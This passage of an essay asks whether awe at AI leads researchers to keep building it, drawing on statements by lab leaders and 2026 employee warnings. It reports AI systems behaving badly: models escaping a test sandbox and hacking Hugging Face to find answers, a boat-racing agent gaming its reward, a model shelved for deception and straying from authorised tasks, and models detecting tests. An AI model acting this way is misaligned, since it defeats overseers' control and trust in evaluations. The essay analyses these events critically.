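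The main change seems to have been in Hinton's forecast. In 2015 he thought AI was at least 55 years away, and by 2023 he thought it might take 20 years or less. He presumably still found discovery just as sweet, so that feeling may have outweighed the danger only while the danger seemed remote. He was also 75 by then and had made his most important discoveries, so he had less to lose by speaking out than a younger researcher would have had.

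Geoffrey Hinton's later warnings sound more reverent than his remark about sweetness. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying, "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us." He meant that people can copy a digital system onto new hardware when the old hardware fails. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

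### Altman on wonders that become routine

The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularize the term "singularity" in a 2005 book. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and that the AI industry was building "a brain for the world" (Altman, 2025). He ended with a sentence in the form of a prayer: "May we scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence."

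Altman writes about a vast subject, the approach of superintelligence, without sounding overwhelmed. He finds it "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He observes that people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes" (the minimum that anyone expects). Nye had noticed that people got used to earlier machines in the same way.

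Altman's confidence therefore depends on awe fading. He argues that living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" because exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If AI's abilities double every year, for example, the gain over the coming year is always twice the gain over the past year. Because the curve looks the same from every point, people can't use its shape to predict a danger that begins at a particular level of ability. NASA's managers were similarly reassured by 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster.

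Altman does name dangers. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and warns that a small misalignment in a system used by hundreds of millions of people could do great harm. He wants companies to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. But he expects progress to keep accelerating and does not suggest slowing it. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* points out that he is hardly a disinterested observer and wrote the essay to persuade as well as inform. His calm tone suits that purpose, so it may not show how he felt.

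### Machines that people grow

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, gave a much more anxious speech in Berkeley four months later. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who turn on the light now find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He called himself "deeply afraid".

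Clark's statement is the clearest expression of threat-based awe among these. He said he was afraid, whether or not AI systems are really conscious, because something very complex is happening inside them that their makers can neither fully explain nor predict. This is close to what psychologists call the need for accommodation.

Clark also called AI "more akin to something grown than something made". Engineers set up the right conditions, and the result is more complex than anything they could have designed. Clark's awe involves less admiration for the builders than the awe Nye described, and in that respect it is more like awe at nature.

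Clark recalled walking around OpenAI's office with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when OpenAI was building its first GPT models (2018 and 2019). He said they felt they were "seeing around a corner others didn't know was there" and were "a little frightened". They co-founded Anthropic in 2021, so if Clark remembers correctly, the awe and fear came before a major decision to keep building. But by the time he told the story, the technology had developed as they expected for several years, which could have made the early feeling seem more prophetic than it was. Anthropic's founders also had another reason to keep building, which was their belief that a careful company should be among the leaders.

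Clark and Amodei also took delight in a demonstration of danger. In December 2016 they published a blog post about an AI they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The AI scored more by circling through the same targets than by finishing the race, so the boat kept going round, hitting walls and catching fire. Amodei said "I love this boat" because it illustrated the safety problem elegantly, and he used it to warn people.

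In the Berkeley speech, Clark wanted AI companies to listen to people outside the industry, and he urged the public to force them to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not call for faster or slower development, so although fear made him want disclosure, it apparently did not make him want delay. He expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, provided companies gave it the resources to grow.

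### "Feel the AGI"

The Atlantic reported in 2023 that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at a company holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he also burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with the wrong goals. He was celebrating the technology's power and acknowledging its danger at about the same time.

In 2023 Sutskever told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Fortune (2025), drawing on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that he expected governments to want the technology so badly that its inventors would need protection. A researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring "literally, a rapture" (quoted in Slashdot). In some Christian teaching, the rapture is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven.

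The bunker remark fits the hypothesis unusually well because Sutskever apparently expected great danger and still planned to release AGI. A bunker would also have given the people inside it the secure position that Kant thought necessary for the sublime. But the word "rapture" came from an anonymous colleague describing what other people believed, not from Sutskever. He may also have thought that another company would build AGI if OpenAI did not.

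By November 2025 Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies were not more careful because it is "very hard to feel the AGI". He said most people who work on AI can't imagine how powerful it will become, because the systems they see every day still make mistakes. He predicted that once AI starts to feel powerful, all the companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety.

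Sutskever's prediction is nearly the reverse of the hypothesis, because he thinks researchers are careless when they feel too little awe. The two ideas could be tested against each other. If he is right, the researchers most impressed by a new model should be the first to ask for delay. He also suggested that capping the power of the strongest systems would help. Yet feeling the power of AI had not stopped him from trying to build superintelligence, and he had turned down an offer from Meta while raising money at a valuation of $32 billion.

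### Amodei before and after September 2026

Dario Amodei has used reverent language both when arguing that a slowdown was unrealistic and when calling for one. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He imagined the same story on thousands of worlds, where each species faces its final test when it learns "to shape sand into machines that think". He added that an earlier, more hopeful essay had felt like writing down beautiful music that had been in his head for years.

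He was just as explicit about danger. He considered five kinds of risk, including AI systems that act against human wishes and terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. He thought misalignment had a real chance of happening, though he did not think disaster was inevitable or even probable from first principles.

Even so, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, others would build it almost as fast. Even if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody could make them stop. He thought a slight moderation was possible at most, with democracies denying their rivals advanced chips for a few years and using the lead to build more carefully.

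This argument is about competition, and in the decision rule it makes p0 nearly as high as p1. Someone with no reverence for AI could accept every step. Amodei called AI "a glittering prize" that makes restraint difficult, which recalls Dyson's "glitter of nuclear weapons". But he was describing a trap for civilization as a whole, and his previous sentence was about trillions of dollars a year.

Eight months later, Amodei (2026) argued the opposite in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that AI developers "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. He wanted work on preventing risks to keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) that he called this growth a warning sign. He still admired the technology, writing in the same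 essay that AI could be the latest in a long line of "technological miracles".

After a summer of more astonishing progress, Amodei wanted to slow down, as Sutskever's prediction implies. If awe made him tolerate danger, that progress should have made him keener to continue. But competition could also explain the change, because a company gives up less by slowing down if its rivals do too. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay. The essay also came four days after his reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

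Amodei also gave a personal motive for building AI. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Someone with that history could value medical progress very highly without feeling any awe of AI.

### Reactions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

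Being overtaken by a machine on one of the most famous problems in mathematics could easily inspire awe, and it is the sort of experience that requires accommodation. But Alpöge's remark is also a plain description of who did what, with no mention of danger or of how fast to proceed. Other mathematicians responded by checking the result. Michael Rubinstein ran computer tests, much as Fermi dropped slips of paper at Trinity, and like Fermi he may have felt more than he recorded.

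### Religious readings

Words like "rapture", "miracles" and "immortality" invite comparison with religion. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Early Christians hoped that God would overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect world and resurrect the righteous in glorified bodies. Geraci found the same promises in predictions that people will escape death by moving their minds into machines. In these predictions, evolution or technological progress takes the place of God.

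If Geraci's comparison holds, reverence could affect decisions even when nobody feels awe at the time. In an apocalyptic story, the end comes whatever people do. A researcher who believes this about AI will think that catastrophe is equally likely whether or not they abstain (p0 = p1), so going on adds no expected harm. The promise of a perfect world also makes the benefit, G, enormous. Together, these beliefs would justify almost any project.

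Apocalyptic stories can also produce despair, and they have led some people to call for AI development to stop. Bostrom combines warning with hope. The New Yorker observed that he often attributes nearly divine abilities to machines, and he argued that people might be unable to control machines with such abilities. But he also said at the Royal Society that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity.

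Amodei criticizes people who discuss AI risk "in a quasi-religious way" and thinks prophecies of salvation are as unhelpful as prophecies of doom. Yet his own essay describes AI as an inevitable "rite of passage" that will test humanity's spirit and soul. These may only be figures of speech, since nonreligious people often use religious words for very large things. Religious language also doesn't show that a danger is imaginary. General Farrell wrote of doomsday and blasphemy after the Trinity test, which detonated a real atomic bomb.

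### AI as a worthy heir

Awe could also affect decisions by changing what people count as a loss. Someone who holds the succession view and reveres AI as humanity's worthy heir may see the end of human control as more like a retirement than a catastrophe.

Suppose a person values a future run by AI s times as much as one run by people. The loss from losing control is then L × (1 − s). If L is 1,000 and s is 0.8, the loss is 200. If the person thinks AI would run things better and sets s at 1.2, the loss becomes −200, which is a gain, so a higher chance of losing control would make the project more attractive. Awe's other effects on the decision rule, lowering the estimated danger and raising G, still leave catastrophe as something to avoid.

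Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, has defended the succession view. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should not resist succession but "embrace and prepare for it". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable: humanity has no single authority or shared opinion about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

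The last step is open to doubt, since a baby has considerable power over its mother, as Hinton pointed out in 2015. Even if all four steps are right, they show only that AI will take over, not that people should welcome it. Sutton welcomes it because he places the arrival of designed intelligence alongside the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them. This view is reverent, but if succession is inevitable, a researcher loses nothing by contributing to it, whether or not it is welcome. Sutton could therefore reach the same decision without the reverence.

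The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews researchers at frontier labs off the record, has heard similar talk. She described some of it to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. At a conference where others worried about what would happen to humans, one man said he was more worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be in charge. He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than humans did. Another influential person told Sun that he was much more interested in what AIs would do with one another in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year.

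The first man seems to revere AI, while the second may just find it more interesting. Sun distinguishes people who believe a more intelligent species deserves more from those who prefer the more interesting thought experiment, which is closer to curiosity. Sun cautions that this is not "the majority belief or common belief within the AI labs". The researchers had other motives for building AI, including optimism about its benefits, a belief that nobody can stop it, and fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass" if they did not make their money in time.

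A researcher can care about AIs and still want people to have a role in the future. Sutskever told Patel that companies should build AI that cares about all sentient life, partly because he expects AI to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then be AIs, so this might not keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion. For the long run, he reluctantly suggested that people could become part AI to stay involved in what happens.

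### Is it marketing?

Many critics doubt that these statements express feelings, because a company that says it is building something godlike is also advertising its product. Vincent Mosco, a Canadian scholar of communication, made a version of this argument about the internet in *The Digital Sublime* (2004). He showed that the internet's promoters repeated earlier promises about electricity and radio, such as an end to war. He thought such myths hide who owns and profits from a technology, and that a technology changes society most after it stops seeming sublime and becomes ordinary.

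In a related argument in the magazine Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan treated talk of superintelligence as a claim to authority. If a godlike machine is coming, the few people who can build it seem entitled to decide how everyone else should respond. Nye thought awe gave engineers this same special standing, but here the engineers encourage the awe themselves.

Warnings of disaster may distract people as effectively as promises do. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* describes a speech by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci at NeurIPS in 2025. When a listener objected that researchers already knew about immediate problems such as chatbot addiction, Tufekci answered, "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." A company may prefer a debate about hypothetical future machines to one about the harm its current products do.

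Reverent talk also impresses colleagues. Sun describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, while founders win admiration with slogans about replacing all human labour. A researcher who speaks of AI with wonder and without fear may be trying to fit in. Clark's speech would have done little to help him fit in with much of the industry, though his audience was sympathetic.

*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) answers the charge of marketing by arguing both that AI executives may be trying to fool the public and that AI may be dangerous enough to kill everyone. A seller's motive doesn't show that a claim is false, but it is a reason to look for other evidence. Some of that evidence comes from people with little to sell. Hinton gave up his job at Google before he began campaigning, and the researchers Sun interviewed spoke off the record, so their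 words could not promote anything. Asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most had no idea and said it was a scary time.

Talk of catastrophe can also harm a company, because it invites regulation and may frighten away customers and recruits. Amodei complains that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit one's own business). But regulation may also benefit a large company that helped to write the rules, because strict rules may hurt a small competitor more.

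These replies mostly defend the warnings, but the hypothesis is about feelings. An executive could describe a real danger accurately while exaggerating how much wonder he feels. Private statements and statements that harm the speaker's own interests are therefore better evidence of awe than polished essays, but much rarer.

### The limits of chosen quotations

A handful of quotations cannot show how common awe is among AI researchers, even if every speaker was sincere. Suppose 5,000 people do technical work at frontier labs. If only 1% of them spoke reverently about AI, those 50 people would be more than enough to supply the quotations above. If half of them did, reporters might still repeat the same five or six famous statements. Editors choose striking remarks, and few would reprint a researcher who called training a model an ordinary day's work. The remark about the bunker, for example,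 came from one man but has appeared in a book, in a magazine and on several websites.

The speakers also differ from ordinary researchers because most of them founded or led companies, which gives them money, rivals and a public role. Most had been building AI for years before they made these statements. Altman wrote about the singularity almost ten years after he helped found OpenAI, so what he felt in 2025 cannot explain why he began.

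Reverent quotations from people who still work at AI companies cannot show on their own whether awe makes researchers more likely to keep building, because they cover only those who feel awe and keep building. Testing this would also require counting researchers who feel awe and stop, and those who feel little awe, whether they keep building or stop. Suppose 80 of 100 awestruck researchers keep building. That would support the hypothesis if only 50 of 100 unmoved researchers did the same, and count against it if 95 did.

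## The warnings by AI lab employees in 2026

The well-known researchers who spoke of AI with reverence mostly kept building it, so we cannot tell from their words alone how reverence affects a decision. In the summer and autumn of 2026, many less famous employees of the leading AI companies said publicly that the technology frightened them. One resigned, most of the others stayed, and several explained their decisions.

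### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

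On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

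akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list that day, when it held 1,134 signatures. Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories ranged from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to recruiters and sales staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, so signing it was hardly an act of defiance there.

The signatories disagreed about the danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to a panicked one. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, reprinted a harsher view from Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction. Soares noted that experts disagree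 about whether AI has a modest or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilization, and said the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its leaders discussed as a step towards artificial general intelligence. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind". According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an even stronger model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Pachocki's warning, in a week of such advances, counts against the idea that awe at AI makes its builders complacent.

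That evening Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". The first post had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

Coxon described AI's power in grand terms, predicting "superhuman systems that can hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026). He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He thought OpenAI had not grasped the stakes.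 He suggested a solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI models. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

Coxon was deeply impressed by AI, yet he stopped building it. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and had signed the July statement. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win grew. He said it was now "just a daily fact" that models detect when someone is testing them. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he expected that a company in a race would eventually skip steps.

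Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still had a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

### Why the others stayed

Within hours, people still working at the labs were agreeing with Coxon. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects many of the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among colleagues, though none of these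 employees resigned in their replies.

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers continue despite the risks because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are in a race with less responsible developers. Commenters on the July statement also repeatedly cited competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, worried most about China, and compared the situation to the Manhattan Project's decision to test the bomb after its physicists had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

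Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this race to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Each lab would prefer everyone slowing down to everyone racing. But a lab can get ahead by racing if its rivals slow down, and it falls behind if it slows down while they race. So each lab races, whether or not anyone there reveres the technology, and they all end up with the outcome they like less.

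The belief in a race may be partly an excuse. Coxon told Axios that what felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help justify pushing ahead. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, similarly said that companies were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem" and that people doing something very dangerous should simply slow down (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, 29 September).

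Safety work is a second reason to stay, and for many of these people the more personal one. Marks works at Anthropic hoping to make extinction less likely. In the decision rule, this means believing that p1 is lower than p0, and that leaving would therefore increase the danger. The belief is plausible for someone whose whole job is to find faults in models. But safety research also makes a company's models easier to sell, and the company can spend the extra revenue on building stronger ones.

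The same doubt applies to Anthropic as a whole. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% if less careful companies race without Anthropic and 10% if Anthropic leads. If Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race enough to add six points to that 10%, the chance becomes 16%, and everyone would have been slightly safer without it. Coxon and his former colleagues largely agree that the danger is serious, and they seem to disagree mainly about quantities like these.

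Some staff also work directly on making AI more capable. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented on the July statement that AI models were doing more of his team's work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous for society. He stayed in the line of work that Coxon left. He gave no reason, but he wanted the ability to slow down and did not say it was time to do so.

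Employees can easily believe that leaving would change nothing, because resignations had changed very little until September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's resignation with earlier ones. Jan Leike's warning when he left OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's drew immediate responses from American senators and British politicians, so one person's departure can have effects far beyond the lost labour. But nobody could have counted on that response, and later resignations would probably get less attention.

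Hardly anyone mentioned fascination. Geoff Penington of OpenAI came close, writing that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. The remark suggests he had enjoyed the search but fear had begun to lessen his enjoyment. Vie McCoy, also at OpenAI, wrote of "a thousand beautiful futures" and a galaxy made possible by "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences". The language is reverent, and McCoy opposed stopping AI development, as the hypothesis would predict. But McCoy also signed the statement and hoped coordination would reduce the risk of disaster.

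Outsiders are more willing to attribute such motives. In testimony to Canada's Parliament (openparliament.ca), the AI researcher David Krueger said the motives include thinking that somebody else will build the technology anyway, wanting to make tons of money and, for some people, wanting to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution. Only the last is close to reverence, and Krueger attributed it only to some people.

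### The price of one percent

Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, denied that money kept him there. He wrote that he would gladly "burn my equity to the ground" to raise humanity's chance of survival by 1%. He added that he and his colleagues were simply scared. The trade-off he offered can be entered directly into the decision rule.

If L, the loss from a catastrophe, is again 1,000 units and his 1% means one percentage point, lowering the danger by that much is worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so his shares must be worth less than 10 to him. Suppose they are worth 5 and he gains nothing else from his job. He should then leave if leaving would lower the danger by more than half a percentage point, because 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

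Almost no employee could believe that. If one engineer's resignation would lower the danger by a thousandth of a percentage point, resigning is worth 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 units, and the shares are worth 500 times as much. So Thomas can be sincere and still have good reason to stay. But his offer commits him to little, because nobody can give him a whole percentage point of safety in exchange. A more revealing question is whether he would give up his shares for a hundredth of a point, which is worth 0.1 units. Someone who said yes would value the money much less.

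### Fear or threat-based awe

These employees report fear more plainly than any other feeling. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying", and David Clyde, who works on pretraining there, felt "quite afraid" of every future without a negotiated slowdown. Fear doesn't imply awe, since people can be terrified of something, such as a car with failing brakes, without finding it vast or hard to comprehend.

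A few comments on the July statement express more than fear. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that its progress kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". Her repeated surprise sounds like the need for accommodation that psychologists include in awe. Michael Tontchev of Meta compared resisting a superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." His description of an immense power and his own helplessness before it is close to threat-based awe.

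Most of the helplessness in the comments, however, concerns rival companies and countries. Someone can feel powerless to stop a race while seeing AI as ordinary software that works alarmingly well. Fear of the technology and frustration with the competition are enough to explain what most of these people wrote, without assuming they felt awe.

Researchers could separate awe from plain fear with better questions. They could ask lab employees how they would feel about an engineered virus with the same chance of killing everyone as AI. If employees felt much the same about the virus, their feeling about AI would probably be plain fear. Researchers could also ask about a superintelligent system that was provably under control. Plain fear should mostly disappear, but awe might remain, because the system would be just as vast and as hard to understand.

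Threat-based awe might keep people at work in a way that plain fear would not. Feeling small and insignificant could lead employees to believe that their own resignation would change nothing. In the decision rule, this belief would shrink the difference between p1 and p0 without changing how dangerous AI seems overall. But the belief is roughly correct for one employee among several thousand, so an investigator would have to find out whether people who feel smaller also think their own choices matter less than colleagues in similar jobs think theirs do.

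The warnings show little sign of the other effects that awe might have on a decision. These employees did not think the danger was small. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" in the Reuters report. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Nor did they treat a catastrophe as a minor loss. Ali Egal of Anthropic's full comment on the July statement was "Think of all we love". They were not comfortable with unknown odds either. Patryk Grzelak, also at Anthropic, wrote that "developing technology shouldn't require a leap of faith for our continued survival". Awe could still have made the work more rewarding for them, but almost nobody said what they liked about it.

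### When labs accepted a cost

OpenAI gave something up for safety at least twice in 2026, so competition leaves the labs at least some choice. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it, and Axios reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they improved their monitoring.

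In September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

OpenAI gave up sales and risked losing customers to its rivals, which is some evidence for Irving's view that a lab can slow down alone. But a deceptive model can embarrass the company that sells it, so caution may also have been good business. The delay was also short, since Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A lab that can delay a release by a few weeks may still be unable to delay one for a year.

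On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower figure means better prediction.

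Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He thought a limit on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

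Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The limits they proposed had not yet constrained OpenAI, because they would apply only if other labs accepted them too. People who keep building mainly because of competition would be expected to set that condition, but people who wanted to look reasonable without ever having to slow down might set it too.

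Amodei's response to Coxon raises a similar suspicion. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", a day after publishing his own call to slow down. As paddo points out, Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Both men thought the danger was grave, but they differed on whether a company that says so should keep building.

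### The conditional walkout

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers each promise to stop improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each of the world's frontier labs make the same promise. They could take leave or insist on doing only safety work. The organisers would keep names secret until enough people had signed, but would publish running totals.

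Suppose a researcher values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 units and would lose 1 unit in pay and career prospects by walking out. Leaving alone would lower the danger by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is worth 0.01 units, so the researcher stays. A pause at all the labs that lowered it by three percentage points would be worth 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 units. If the researcher's signature completed the number required for that pause, they would gain all 30 units by giving up 1, and would walk out without feeling any differently about AI.

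This reasoning has weaknesses. A researcher who expects many others to sign could keep working and let them make the sacrifice. One reader of the proposal estimated that less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's pause would need their staff to join as well. Some researchers also have much more to lose than others. Those on American H-1B work visas would have only 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs, and workers at Chinese labs might face worse than dismissal.

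Nobody has launched the pledge, so it shows only that its author thinks researchers feel powerless alone. The more than 1,200 signatures on the July statement support the same idea, though signing required almost no sacrifice. The proposal is modeled on a more encouraging case. Biologists who had pioneered work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, agreed to halt it because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The proposal calls this research "cool", so researchers do sometimes give up work that fascinates them. But these biologists did not have a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars for their results.

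### Those who speak in public

The people who issued these warnings are not a random sample of AI researchers. In a count reproduced by Mowshowitz, the number of signatures equaled 9.8% of the employees listed on LinkedIn at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Many other employees may not have heard of the statement on its first day, and some may have agreed with it but preferred not to sign. Only 70 of the signatories left a public comment.

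The people who replied to Coxon were an even more self-selected group. Hubinger and Marks work on safety. So did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June and wrote that his job there had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. People choose such jobs partly because they are already worried. Lichtenberg also describes how one visible opinion can encourage others to voice the same view, until agreement looks wider than it is. An employee who thought Coxon was wrong had little to gain by disputing a post that a hundred million people had seen.

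The bias probably affects the reasons people gave as well as the size of their fears. People can respectably cite competition or safety work, but not delight, as a reason for building something that might kill everyone. Teller admitted that he worked on the bomb because its problems interested him, but he did so in a letter to his friend Szilard. A researcher who stays at a lab because AI thrills them would be unlikely to say so under a post about human extinction.
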